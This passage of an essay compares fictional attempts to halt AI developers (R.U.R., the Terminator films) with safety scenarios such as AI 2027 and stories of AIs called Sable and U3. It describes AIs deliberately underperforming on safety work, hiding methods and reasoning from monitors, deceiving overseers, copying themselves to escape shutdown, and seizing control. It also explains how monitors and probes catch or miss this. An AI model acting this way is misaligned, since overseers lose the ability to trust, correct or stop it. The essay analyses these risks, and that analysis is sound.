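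OpenAI's summary of the review adds that the board acted hastily, without a full inquiry or a chance for Altman to respond, and that it was entitled to dismiss him although his conduct did not require it. The lawyers examined some 30,000 documents, but OpenAI did not release the full report, as the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *OpenAI has ‘full confidence’ in CEO Sam Altman after investigation* noted, so outsiders cannot check the reasoning. Directors overseeing a risky technology need a chief executive who tells them the truth, so distrust could have mattered for safety even if no particular product alarmed them, though this is an inference and not a finding.

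The real reversal also looks less like a contest between innocence and greed. Most of OpenAI's employees, including Sutskever, signed a letter calling for Altman's return. Sutskever later testified that he was trying to hold the company together. The directors had seen Sutskever's screenshots, but the staff had little more than a public statement that Altman had not been consistently candid. The board had convinced itself, but its decision surprised everyone whose cooperation it needed. Altman didn't behave as if he was certain to win, either. Mother Jones describes text messages, later released in court, in which he pleads with Murati for his job.

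Borisov chose not to meet Sutskever. In the Los Angeles Times' *Yura Borisov on 'Artificial,' what AI can't do and life after 'Anora'* (2026), he says he stopped copying Sutskever's mannerisms when he realised the film was neither a documentary nor a parody. Sutskever considered his chief executive's removal for a year without revealing it, which would have been hard for a man who literally could not lie.

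Amazon financed the film *Artificial* for about $40 million and dropped it in June 2026. *We saw ‘Artificial’ before everyone else* (Bogen, 2026) attributes the decision to Amazon's business ties with OpenAI. Altman says he had nothing to do with it, according to *Sam Altman Insists He Had Nothing to Do With Amazon’s Decision* (Welch, 2026).

### Real attempts in 2026

In TheWrap's *Andrew Garfield Admits He Had ‘Deep Admiration’ for Sam Altman*, Garfield recalls watching Altman tell Congress about the risks of AI and thinking him courageous. Fictional developers rarely warn legislators. In *Ex Machina*, Nathan Bateman shares his prediction that humanity will end with only one guest, on a mountain.

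In 2026, some of the warnings again came from people who build AI. In July, employees issued a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*, a title that suggests slowing down rather than stopping. In September, Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic. Cheshire quotes him as saying that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that executives who sound measured in the press admit their fear in private.

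Later that month OpenAI shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Reuters reported that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope during internal tests (*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, September 2026). Like Richard Hendricks, OpenAI found a problem before a launch and held back, but it didn't need to stage a disaster to explain why.

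These efforts stretched over months and involved many people, none of whom could settle the matter alone, so a film-maker would struggle to find a turning point. It is also unclear how much they influenced OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, since the company had its own test results and might have done the same if nobody had written a letter or resigned. Withholding the model from the public is also a limited step, because OpenAI still has it and can decide to release it later.

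## Why does stopping one developer so often fail or make things worse?

OpenAI could withhold GPT-6.1 Astra, but it could not make other companies do the same. Fictional developers are in a similar position, and even when one gives up for good, the catastrophe often comes anyway. Sometimes the intervention itself causes it, sometimes another developer builds the machine a few years later, and sometimes the machine is already out of control when the warning arrives.

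### Helena Glory and the robots

In Čapek's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (1923), the English stage version of his 1920 play, a company on a remote island makes workers out of artificial flesh. Helena Glory, a president's daughter, arrives hoping to free them. Harry Domin, the general manager, tells her that robots have no feelings. He also says that within ten years they will produce so much that nobody will be poor or have to work, and by lunchtime she has agreed to marry him.

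The catastrophe reaches the island ten years later, on the anniversary of her arrival. By then governments have armed the robots and used them in many wars. The order of events is easy to get wrong:

1. About three years before the anniversary, Dr Gall, the company's head of physiology, secretly starts to make some robots more human. Helena has begged him to, because she thinks robots who resemble people will not hate them.
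2. Six months before, Domin notices signs of trouble. He orders a gunboat in case they need to escape, but keeps the factory running.
3. About a week before, news comes that robots at Le Havre have formed an organisation and issued a manifesto. Then the ships and telegrams stop.
4. On the morning of the anniversary, Helena asks Domin to close the factory, and he puts her off. She saves Radius, one of Gall's altered robots, from destruction, although he has just told her that he wants to be master over people. Gall explains that women have stopped having children, that the shareholders refuse to cut production and that every government wants more robots. Helena burns both copies of the manuscript that explains how to make them.
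5. The managers come in celebrating, because the mail boat is on time and they think the revolt has failed. Only now does Helena learn that the manuscript was their "trump card". They had planned to escape with it and dictate terms to robots who could not reproduce without it.
6. The boat turns out to carry nothing but leaflets telling robots to kill all mankind. Robots surround the house.
7. During the siege, Gall and Helena confess to the alterations. The managers decide to trade the manuscript for their lives, and Domin goes to fetch it. Helena has to tell them that she has burned it.

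Busman, the business manager, takes half a billion in cash out to the robots and dies on a fence his colleagues electrified. Radius leads the attack. Fabry, the chief engineer, had a chance to shoot Radius from the window, but Helena begged him not to. The robots kill everyone except Alquist, a builder, whom they spare because he works with his hands.

A year later the robots are dying out, and Alquist cannot rediscover the formula. Then he meets two robots, Primus and another Helena, who laugh and each offer to die in the other's place. He calls them Adam and Eve and lets them go.

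Helena's request to Gall probably helped cause the revolt. She explains that she wanted robots to be more like people, and Domin answers that "nobody can hate man more than man." The managers disagree about how much her request mattered. Gall thinks it explains everything. Busman replies that Gall altered only about one robot in a million, and he blames the number of robots, which the company made because customers kept ordering them. But Radius is one of Gall's robots, and a synopsis printed with the 1923 edition describes the few hundred he altered as enough to make ringleaders. Gall and Busman could both be right, since a huge robot army was already dangerous and Helena's well-meant request may have given it leaders.

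The burning comes too late to have caused the revolt, but it destroys the formula, the only thing the managers could offer the robots. It is hard to say whether the robots would have accepted it. A year later Radius offers Alquist the whole earth for the formula, but during the siege the robots may not have known they needed it. In the fuller text summarised by Seton Hill University's *RUR*, their leader celebrates victory by promising to build "a thousand steam-powered mothers", and the robots learn only afterwards that they can't.

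Helena was right that the factory should close, and she lived with Domin, who could close it. She made a terrible mistake about how to do it because Domin and his friends had hidden the danger and their plan for dealing with it to avoid worrying her. They are at least as much to blame as she is. In another translation, Čapek's *R.U.R*, Alquist blames science, technology, Domin and himself in a single speech. According to Seton Hill University's *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)*, Čapek complained that critics paid too much attention to the robots and said he was "much more interested in men".

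Burning the formula does permanently end robot production, because nobody can reconstruct it. Helena might have saved everyone if she had burned it ten years earlier. But burning it much later would have achieved nothing, because Domin was about to open a factory in every country, and each would presumably have needed its own copy.

### Skynet without Cyberdyne

Few people who try to stop a developer can destroy the only copy of the work. *Replaceability* is the degree to which someone else would build the same machine if this developer stopped. The *Terminator* series returns to this problem repeatedly, mostly by undoing the victory that Sarah Connor and Miles Dyson won at Cyberdyne in *Terminator 2*.

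Jonathan Mostow's *Terminator 3: Rise of the Machines* (2003) most directly undoes Sarah and John Connor's apparent success in preventing the war. Sarah has died of leukaemia, and her son John lives without a fixed address. Skynet sends a new machine, the T-X, to kill the people who will later help him, including a vet, Kate Brewster. A reprogrammed Terminator arrives to protect John and Kate, and tells John that he and his mother only postponed the war. The US Air Force has taken over Cyberdyne's project, and Kate's father, General Robert Brewster, runs it.

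In *Terminator 3*, Brewster thinks Skynet isn't ready, but a computer virus is crippling military networks and his superiors want Skynet to remove it. He switches it on moments before John and Kate reach him, not knowing that the virus is Skynet itself. The T-X shoots Brewster, who sends the pair to a mountain base before he dies. They expect to blow up a central computer there, but find only an old fallout shelter. Skynet is software running on machines all over the world, so there is no centre to attack. The Terminator destroys the T-X and itself, Skynet launches the missiles, and John starts answering radio calls from survivors.

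In the television series *Terminator: The Sarah Connor Chronicles* (2008–2009), Sarah, John and a friendly Terminator called Cameron jump from 1999 to 2007 to look for Skynet's next developer. They find Andy Goode, a phone salesman and former Cyberdyne intern who has built a chess computer called the Turk. Sarah likes him and can't bring herself to kill him, so she burns down his house with the Turk inside. Andy then builds a better Turk. Derek Reese, a soldier from the future who knows Andy will help create Skynet, shoots him dead, but by then someone has stolen the machine. Cameron gets information about the theft from Andy's partner, Dimitri, then walks away as gunmen arrive to kill Dimitri.

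None of this stops the Turk. It ends up with Catherine Weaver, a shape-shifting machine from the future who runs a technology company, and she develops it into an AI called John Henry. In the last episode, viewers learn that she wants John Henry to fight Skynet, which somebody else is apparently building, so Andy may have died for inventing the AI best able to oppose Skynet. The series, which Fox cancelled, ends with John following Weaver into a future where nobody has heard of him.

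In Tim Miller's *Terminator: Dark Fate* (2019), which ignores both of these sequels, Sarah has prevented Skynet, but people will later build Legion, an AI designed for cyberwarfare. A Terminator that Skynet sent before the future changed still kills John in 1998. Two decades later, Legion sends a machine back to Mexico City to kill Dani Ramos, a car worker. A soldier called Grace, who has never heard of Skynet, comes from the same future to protect her. Grace and the Terminator that killed John, which has since developed a conscience, die destroying Legion's machine. Sarah and Dani drive off to prepare for the war. Nobody looks for the people who will build Legion, and the film never shows them.

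The raid on Cyberdyne delays the war by about seven years in *Rise of the Machines*, fourteen in the *Chronicles* and more than twenty in *Dark Fate*. Giving several billion people twenty more years of ordinary life is a major achievement, though Sarah doesn't see it that way. But nobody uses the time to change how governments handle such machines, so the next developer starts with the same incentives as the last.

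### Warnings that come too late

General Brewster has doubts and the authority to act on them, but Skynet has already released itself by the time he has to decide whether to release it. The developers in "With Folded Hands" and *Colossus* also turn against their machines only when they can no longer control them.

These delays serve the plot, but they also have a realistic cause. Evidence of danger tends to improve as the machine becomes more capable and harder to stop, so someone who insists on strong proof will usually get it too late to use it. Domin saw signs of trouble six months before the siege, and he thought they justified a gunboat but not closing a profitable factory. A week of silence from the outside world was much stronger evidence, but by then the robots held the railways, the ships and the weapons.

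### Would someone else have invented it?

The later *Terminator* stories assume that if Dyson doesn't build Skynet, somebody else will build something like it. Historians and sociologists have tested this kind of assumption by studying inventions that several people made independently. Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 of these in *Are Inventions Inevitable?* and concluded that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place, and does not depend on any one inventor. At least six men, for example, claimed to have invented the electric railway. In a passage Kelly (2010) quotes, Ogburn and Thomas suggest that it was bound to be invented once railways and electric motors existed.

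By 1961, the sociologist Robert Merton had found 261 examples of multiple discovery, according to an essay by Brian Potter quoted on the blog (Roughly) Daily, and had noticed that several people had identified the phenomenon independently. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he argued that discoveries become "virtually inevitable" once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Both conditions seem to hold for AI today. They fit Dyson much less well, because he was copying a chip from the future that no other engineer had seen.

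Clancy objects in *How common is independent discovery?* that these lists show that several people can have the same idea, but not how often they do. Their compilers did not survey all inventions, so the lists leave out those with a single inventor. A list of 148 simultaneous inventions would look the same whether they were half of all important inventions or one in a thousand.

It is also unclear what counts as the same invention. Some "paper twins", scientific papers that report the same discovery, are more alike than others, according to an article at INSEAD Knowledge. Ogburn and Thomas's list includes the steamboat, with five claimants. Two of them were Jouffroy, who ran a steamboat on a French river in 1783, and Fulton, who began his service on the Hudson in 1807. A historian might call that one invention, but the 24 years between the two boats would be valuable to someone trying to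 prevent a catastrophe.

Some inventions arrive long after they become possible. Ridley's example is the wheeled suitcase, for which Bernard Sadow applied for a patent only in 1970. In another essay quoted by (Roughly) Daily, Potter describes the maser, the forerunner of the laser. Its scientific ingredients had been available for decades before the physicist Charles Townes combined them. If someone had talked Townes out of it, the maser might have arrived much later.

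A developer is probably easy to replace when many well-funded teams are openly racing to make the same invention, and harder to replace when the invention depends on an odd idea or a single manuscript. The belief that someone else would build it anyway is also convenient for a developer. Nathan Bateman in *Ex Machina* thinks that machines like Ava were only a matter of time, and Busman insists that demand, not management, controls how many robots the company makes. Either may be right that others would have done the same, but even a replaceable developer affects when the machine arrives and how carefully it is built.

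### Five teams

Suppose five teams could each build a machine that would be enough on its own to cause a catastrophe. A very persuasive person visits all five and has a 90% chance of convincing each to stop for good. If the teams decide independently, the chance that all five stop is 0.9 to the fifth power, or about 59%. On average 4.5 teams stop, but there is still about a 41% chance that at least one continues. To have a 90% chance of stopping all five, the person would need about a 98% chance of convincing each team.

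Suppose only the leading team stops. If it would have finished in 24 months and the next team in 30, stopping delays the AI by six months, assuming the second team keeps to its schedule. The delay is shorter if the leader's engineers join the rival, and longer if the rival was relying on copying the leader's results. If the leader was only two weeks ahead, stopping achieves almost nothing by itself.

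Independence is the least realistic assumption, because the teams read the same news and watch one another. The answer can move a long way in either direction:

| What connects the teams | Chance that all five stop |
|---|---|
| Nothing: each decides independently, with probability 0.9 | 0.59 |
| A shared shock, such as a public accident, may frighten them all | 0.65 |
| The last team sees the others leave and wants the prize | 0.33 |
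| One rule binds all five | The chance that the rule passes and everyone obeys it |

In the shared-shock case, an accident has an even chance of happening. Each team stops with probability 0.99 after an accident and 0.81 without one. Each team's overall chance of stopping is still 0.9, but the teams are more likely to make the same decision. In the third case, four teams each stop with probability 0.9 and the fifth stops with probability 0.5.

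A rule that all five developers obey needs only a 0.6 chance of success to do slightly better than five highly persuasive private conversations. But if the rule fails, all five may carry on. In *Silicon Valley*, Richard Hendricks tries to create a shared shock by staging a failure, whereas Sarah Connor deals with one team at a time.

### Do the writers just need a sequel?

Another explanation for these failures is that studios want sequels. *Terminator 2* cost about $100 million and took about $520 million at the box office. A studio that wants another film needs another war, so it has to undo Sarah's success, and the easiest way is to have someone else build Skynet. Cameron had already cut an ending set in a peaceful future, which would have made a sequel much harder to write.

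Suspense is a weaker explanation, because it only requires the danger to last until near the end. *WarGames* is very tense even though the missiles never launch. The need for a sequel does give a writer a reason to let the threat survive the last scene.

If commercial motives are the main cause, interventions should fail more often in stories whose makers hope to continue them than in stand-alone works and final episodes. Hendricks succeeds in his show's last episode, and the heroes of *Person of Interest* destroy Samaritan at the end of its final season. *Terminator Zero* left its rival AI in power at the end of what turned out to be its only season. *R.U.R.* fits this explanation poorly, since Čapek kills nearly everyone in a play that needed no sequel.

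If writers are instead making a serious point about replaceability, we would expect them to show the other developers and give them reasons to build the machine. We would also expect interveners who stop one team to fail more often than those who reach all of them. The *Chronicles* fit this explanation fairly well, because Andy's machine passes through the hands of people who each have a use for it. *Dark Fate* fits it poorly, because Legion has the same role in the plot as Skynet but no developer anyone could warn.

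A handful of famous titles can't establish which explanation is right. A proper test would take a large sample of films, such as the 142 that Cave and colleagues examined, and record whether each intervention worked, whether the audience sees a rival developer, and whether the makers planned a sequel when they wrote the ending. It would have to use those plans, not the sequels that eventually appeared, because studios also commission sequels to films that were never meant to have one. Both explanations can also be true of the same film, since a producer who needs the war to come back will naturally choose the excuse that audiences find easiest to believe.

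## How do AI safety writers use the turning point in their own scenarios?

AI safety researchers who write scenario fiction want readers to act differently while there is still time, so they work out more carefully than most film-makers when a developer could stop and what might persuade it to do so.

Writers of scenario fiction usually date each step, often to the month, while a novelist can leave the year vague and never explain how the machine works. Scenario writers also invent companies that readers can match to real ones, and they set out their assumptions so that other people can dispute them. This makes their work easier to check than a film such as *Ex Machina*.

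The best-known example is *AI 2027*, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. Kokotajlo had written a shorter scenario, "What 2026 Looks Like", in 2021. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, Alexander recalls that the earlier scenario later read like a "somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the intervening years. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote it, and his job limited what he could say in public. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to produce the sequel.

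The team wrote the scenario one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, and Alexander rewrote the text to make it livelier. They finished the catastrophic ending first, then wrote a more hopeful one from roughly the same premises. They say they aim to predict accurately, not give advice, but they also hope to start a debate about how to steer towards a better future.

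### What OpenBrain notices

In AI 2027, OpenBrain is the leading American AI company and DeepCent is its Chinese rival. AI 2027 names nobody inside OpenBrain. The company's CEO, safety team and board disagree with one another, which makes it much closer to a real AI company than Nathan Bateman's mountain estate in Ex Machina.

OpenBrain uses each of its AIs to help build the next. In March 2027, it lets Agent-3 reason in long strings of numbers, called neuralese, instead of written English. Agent-3 becomes more capable, but researchers can no longer simply read its reasoning. By September, 300,000 copies of its successor, Agent-4, are working at about 50 times human speed.

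Agent-4 is misaligned because its training rewards success at difficult tasks and, outside a narrow range of subjects, cannot distinguish honest claims from ones that only look honest. Agent-4 ends up wanting to continue its research and gain influence, and it treats the company's rules as an annoyance. It plans to design the next system, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 instead of OpenBrain.

The safety team then collects three pieces of evidence:

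- When Agent-3, which monitors Agent-4, adds random noise to copies of it, they get better at some safety research. Noise ought to make them worse, so Agent-4 may have been putting effort into doing the work badly.
- Probes that work loosely like brain scans suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover, sometimes when its task gives it no reason to.
- Experiments with deliberately misaligned models show that OpenBrain's methods could not reliably detect or remove this kind of scheming if it existed.

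The evidence against Agent-4 is inconclusive. The probes give false alarms, and the experiments show only that OpenBrain would miss a scheming AI, not that it has one. The researchers have nothing like the metal hand that convinces Miles Dyson in *Terminator 2*. They still want OpenBrain to stop using Agent-4, bring back Agent-3, and have it design a system that people can understand, even if it is less capable. The company's leaders are interested, but DeepCent is only two months behind.

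In October, a whistleblower gives the team's memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House sets up an Oversight Committee of company leaders and officials, and the worried researchers make their case to it. The CEO pretends to be neutral and proposes a compromise, in which Agent-4 gets more safety training and closer monitoring while work continues at almost full speed.

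### Two votes

*AI 2027* splits into two endings at the committee's decision. In the race ending, the members vote 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. In the slowdown ending, they vote 6–4 to slow down and reassess. Only two members would have to change sides to reverse either result.

In the scenario, the committee votes to slow down because of public pressure and its members' own fear of misalignment. But the public is just as angry before the vote to race, and the committee has heard the same evidence. Nobody produces a new test result or makes a better argument. This may accurately show how close such a decision could be, but it gives little help to anyone who someday has to win that vote.

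After the vote to continue, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that remove the warning signs but not the misalignment. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which understands office politics better than any human. It knows what evidence would make the committee stop and makes sure none appears. When China offers large concessions in return for a pause, OpenBrain's leaders ask the President, "Why stop when we are winning?" December 2027 is probably the last month when people could have kept control.

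Agent-5 and its Chinese counterpart encourage an arms race, then arrange a peace treaty that replaces both of them with a shared successor, Consensus-1. The successor serves the two AIs, though people think it will serve both countries. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 finds humans in the way of its factories and kills nearly all of them with biological weapons. Drones hunt down the survivors, and robots scan the brains of the dead and store the copies. Years later, creatures bioengineered from the human design sit in office-like rooms, watching screens and approving of everything they see.

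After the vote to slow down, the committee leaves Agent-4 running but locks the shared memory that its half a million copies use to communicate, so they have to message one another in English. OpenBrain also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate older copies of Agent-4 and ask each one the same questions. The copies can't coordinate their answers, and their lies contradict one another. The researchers discover that Agent-4 has mostly worked out how to read an AI's inner workings and has been hiding the method. The evidence persuades OpenBrain's leaders to shut it down.

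The Oversight Committee's limited, reversible step is the most useful part of the scenario for anyone planning a real intervention. It makes Agent-4 less dangerous and also produces the missing evidence. Domin in *R.U.R.* instead waited for strong evidence until he could no longer use it.

### What the good ending still needs

OpenBrain next builds Safer-1, which is still misaligned but reasons in English, so people can see it plotting. Safer-2 has the right goals, and by April 2028 the company has a superintelligence, Safer-4. It helps end the confrontation with China, where protests and a bloodless coup later bring down the government with help from the AIs. People grow rich and start settling the solar system.

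The vote in October 2027 doesn't secure any of this. The following also have to go right:

1. No copy of Agent-4 has already escaped, and the isolated copies fail to coordinate their lies.
2. Safer-1's written reasoning shows what it is really thinking, and it remains useful although it speeds up research only 20 times, against Agent-4's 70.
3. The heads of the other leading American AI companies let the President close their projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain, which then has half the world's supply.
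4. Nobody in the new leadership uses the AI to seize power, though a few are tempted.
5. China considers going to war over the American lead but doesn't.
6. By January 2028, researchers find a training method that gives an AI the right goals and does not merely teach it to appear to have them.
7. Safer-4 is aligned, although human researchers can no longer keep up with it, and AIs wrote most of the tests.
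8. DeepCent's misaligned superintelligence prefers a bargain to a fight.

In the slowdown ending, the committee votes for caution once and then goes back to racing, this time without disaster. Safer-3 offers the President an option that includes a deal with China and more time to address the risks, but he chooses to try to win. Some researchers beg for a delay before Safer-4 designs its successors, but OpenBrain carries on because DeepCent is close behind.

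Even in the good ending of *AI 2027*, a small committee controls the most powerful technology ever built. OpenBrain releases a version of Safer-4 to the public with secret instructions to improve people's opinion of AI. Rodriguez and Cox describe the two endings as human extinction and an irreversible concentration of power. The *AI 2027* authors say they prefer the slowdown vote to the race vote but don't endorse much of what follows it. They have since published a separate scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, about what they think should happen.

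### How events have compared so far

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares the first part of the scenario with what happened. Measurable progress had been about 65% as fast as predicted, while most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, slightly more than the predicted $18 billion, but the best result on a coding test in mid-2025 was 74.5%, well short of the predicted 85%.

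In the scenario, AI goes from fully automated coding to superintelligence during 2027. At 65% of that pace, the same change would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029. The team expected computing power and research staff to grow more slowly, so it moved the estimate to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Their mistake about competition matters more to the plot. They had imagined OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of other companies, but in early 2026 they put the real gap between the top American developers at zero to two months. OpenBrain could use part of a nine-month lead to work on safety, but a lead of a few weeks would leave very little time for it. The team's follow-up scenario, *What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control* (2026), gives OpenBrain two rivals only a month behind and reconsiders whether the company could simply shut Agent-4 down.

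In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their timelines had become slightly shorter. On 5 November, METR published a report by four researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic. According to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), the researchers concluded that development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Kokotajlo now says that the rapid self-improvement he described seems to be "happening in 2027 after all".

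Outsiders can't properly check the METR conclusion because Anthropic withheld the most important data. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam uses figures released by OpenAI and Google to argue that AI handles much shorter tasks in real research than the scenario predicted, and that the gap is growing. In *Quickly, There’s No Time*, the blogger TheZvi puts the chance that an AI will be able to fully automate AI research by the end of 2027 at somewhat below 50%.

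All these comparisons are about speed. They give very little evidence of whether an AI like Agent-4 would turn against its developers, or how ten frightened people would vote. AI 2027 treats its forecast for 2025 and 2026 as much better grounded than the part that contains the turning point.

### Sable, U3 and the Omega Team

Other safety writers put the moment of decision elsewhere. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), includes a story about an AI called Sable. Its developer, Galvanic, runs it overnight on 200,000 processors to work on famous math problems. Sable reasons in a form that people can't read. During the night it works out that it could achieve more with fewer restrictions, and it hides this conclusion from Galvanic.

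Once customers are using Sable, it copies itself out of Galvanic's control, gets hold of money and recruits people to help it. It later arranges the release of a virus that causes cancer. Desperate governments give AI more computing power in the hope of finding cures, which is what Sable wanted. It becomes a superintelligence and uses up the Earth's resources, and everyone dies.

Galvanic's staff notice almost nothing while they can still act. They could cancel the overnight run, but they have no suspicious memo to read and no vote to hold. This suits the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares, who think that nobody knows how to build a superintelligence safely and that the first serious failure will be the last. In their view, better warnings inside a company would come too late, so they want governments to ban the attempt.

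In "How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 Years" (2025), the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer invents a company called OpenEye and a model called U3. OpenEye's engineers know they can no longer read U3's reasoning, but they hand it more and more of their research because it is extremely useful and competitors are close. U3 takes control of the company's computers, spreads abroad, helps start a war between the United States and China, and releases biological weapons. The few survivors live in enclosed settlements that U3 maintains.

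OpenEye's best chance to stop comes when its engineers realise they can no longer follow U3's thoughts. OpenBrain has the same chance in March 2027, seven months before the committee votes. Stopping then would only require giving up an efficient new technique, and nobody would have to suspect the AI of anything. Kokotajlo and his co-authors say that if AIs still reason mostly in honest English when they begin to automate research, people will notice misalignment far more easily and the story will be more optimistic.

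In an older story, which opens Max Tegmark's *Life 3.0* (2017), the developers know exactly what they have built. They are the Omega Team, a secret group inside a large company, and their AI is called Prometheus. They worry constantly that it will escape, so they keep it off the internet and choose businesses with that risk in mind. For example, they prefer films to computer games, because a game would put software written by Prometheus on other people's machines. Prometheus earns them a fortune, first from small online jobs and then from entertainment and new technology. They buy news organisations, win over voters and weaken governments, until one organisation effectively runs the world. Tegmark ends the story without revealing what they plan to do next.

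The Omegas never see a reason to stop, because nothing goes wrong from their point of view. The people who might object don't know that Prometheus exists. Tegmark's premise of a single team with no close rivals looks dated beside a race that the AI Futures Project measures in weeks. But his story's ending is the closest match to the slowdown ending, in which the machine obeys and the remaining question is whom it obeys.

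### An exercise in hope?

Max Harms, who works at MIRI, admires *AI 2027* and finds its race ending realistic. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, where he speaks for himself and not the institute, he says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles" and that readers should treat it as "an exercise in hope".

Harms's best objection is that the slowdown vote gives Agent-4 a reason to escape from its data centre. *AI 2027* asks why it would bother when OpenBrain keeps giving it more responsibility. Harms answers that Agent-4 will have read *AI 2027*, so it will know that a committee might shut it down and will prepare by copying itself elsewhere. He also doubts that political leaders would take misalignment so seriously, since they are used to managing people and would probably ask for better supervision. He expects that if one country stopped to rebuild its AI, the other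 would overtake it.

Real events partly support his first point. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face got past their controls, although they were far weaker than Agent-4 and had no plan to survive a vote. If Harms is right, the turning point came when OpenBrain put Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity, or when it could no longer read the thoughts of Agent-4's predecessor. Both happened before October 2027, when the committee members think they are at the turning point.

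The authors have a partial defence against Harms's complaint about miracles in the slowdown. They asked what would most plausibly leave humans in control once things had already gone badly wrong, and the answer needed a lot of luck. They don't present the slowdown as likely or as a plan. On this reading, the miracles show how bad a position OpenBrain is in by October. A reader who wants a happy ending may miss this, because the authors tell the slowdown in the same confident tone as the race.

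### A pitch for the company?

The blogger SE Gyges objects to what the scenario is likely to make readers want. Gyges reads it as a version of OpenAI's business plan. In the slowdown ending, the President closes OpenBrain's American competitors, and OpenBrain absorbs their staff and computers. Only an American AI ever becomes aligned, so keeping the world safe and helping America win require the same thing. Gyges thinks readers such as Vice President J. D. Vance come away more worried about China than about safety.

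The race ending is hard to reconcile with this account. In it, the American company stays ahead with its government's backing, and its AI kills everyone. An advertisement for OpenAI would be unlikely to include a CEO who pretends to be neutral while steering the committee towards disaster. Kokotajlo also broke with OpenAI, though Gyges replies that a former employee can reject some of the company's decisions and still share its assumptions, including its faith in computing power.

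Gyges has a stronger case about the slowdown ending. AI 2027 says that it doesn't recommend the merger, but it makes the merger one of the steps that save humanity, and it shows no comparable success for a treaty negotiated before superintelligence exists. A reader who remembers the plot but forgets the disclaimer could easily conclude that the safest policy is to give one American project control of everything.

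### Who else has a superintelligence?

In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, disputes the scenario's step from a powerful AI to everyone's death. He points out that the leading AI gains godlike powers while everyone else's defences hardly improve, even though medicine in the same scenario has cured cancer and ageing by 2029.

He estimates how much defenses could slow the biological attack. Better ventilation and ultraviolet lamps might cut the spread of an airborne disease to a quarter. Tests that tell people within hours that they are infected might cut it to a third of what remains, and a stronger immune system might divide it by another 1.5. Together these would reduce the spread eighteenfold (4 × 3 × 1.5), which he thinks would be enough to stop even measles. He argues that if the strongest AI can cover the prairies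 with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can install some lamps and sensors. A good chance that the attack would partly fail might be enough to deter an AI that already has a comfortable position.

Buterin admits that this requires that local authorities control their own security, that the leading AI be unable to hack all their defences, and that it not persuade everyone that defences are unnecessary. The race ending does not meet these conditions. By 2030 the AIs have captured governments and the media, and the second-strongest AI, DeepCent's, has already made a deal with the strongest, so people have no powerful AI on their side to install the lamps.

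That is still the authors' assumption, and a great deal depends on it. Buterin's argument also applies to the slowdown ending, where the President puts half the world's computing power into one project. If that project's AI had been misaligned, nobody would have had anything comparable to resist it with. Buterin also favours slowing down superintelligence, but he would use the time to spread defences widely, which would let people still do something useful after the committee had voted the wrong way.

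### Why a detailed story feels likelier than it is

*AI 2027* is persuasive partly because it contains so much detail, but every added detail is another thing that could turn out to be wrong. In an example Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported in 1983, they asked one group of professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group about a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by such a break. The second group gave the higher probability, even though every future that contains both events also contains the break in relations. The invasion supplied a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine.

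The probabilities of the steps in a story multiply, as they did for the five teams that all had to stop. If each of the eight conditions for the good ending has an 80% chance, given that the earlier ones have held, the chance of all eight is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17%. At 90% each, it is about 43%. For an even chance overall, each condition needs about 92%. These figures are only illustrations, and nobody knows the real ones.

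Harms makes a related criticism of the authors' method, which is to choose the most plausible next step each time. This leaves out wars, scandals and sudden laws because no particular one is likely, even though some surprise is almost certain. He compares this to how people underestimate the time a building project will take. The resulting scenario can be more likely than any other single story and still be unlikely. The authors say that 2027 was their most likely year for AGI when they published, but that their median estimates were somewhat later.

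The multiplication applies to the race ending too, but a low probability for that story doesn't mean the danger is low. If Chinese spies never steal Agent-2, the detailed story is false, but everyone may still die. Suppose six different routes lead to catastrophe, no two of them can happen together, and each has a 10% chance. Any one story about it is then probably wrong, but the total risk is 60%. Yudkowsky and Soares reason this way when they say that you can expect to lose to a much stronger chess player without being able to predict the moves. The argument is sound if AI would be that much stronger and would be an opponent, but no amount of detail about Sable can establish either.

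There may also be several routes to safety, so a low probability for the eight steps doesn't make disaster the only alternative. Progress could stall, alignment could prove easier than expected, or governments could agree on limits years before anyone builds an Agent-4.

The same calculation suggests that an intervener should work on the weakest step. Raising one step's probability from 50% to 90% nearly doubles the chance that the whole chain succeeds, while raising another's from 90% to 95% increases it by only about a twentieth. If Harms is right about Agent-4, the weakest step in the slowdown ending is the assumption that it hasn't already escaped, and winning two more committee votes wouldn't make that assumption any more likely to be true.

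## What hopes do the stories offer, and what would each require?

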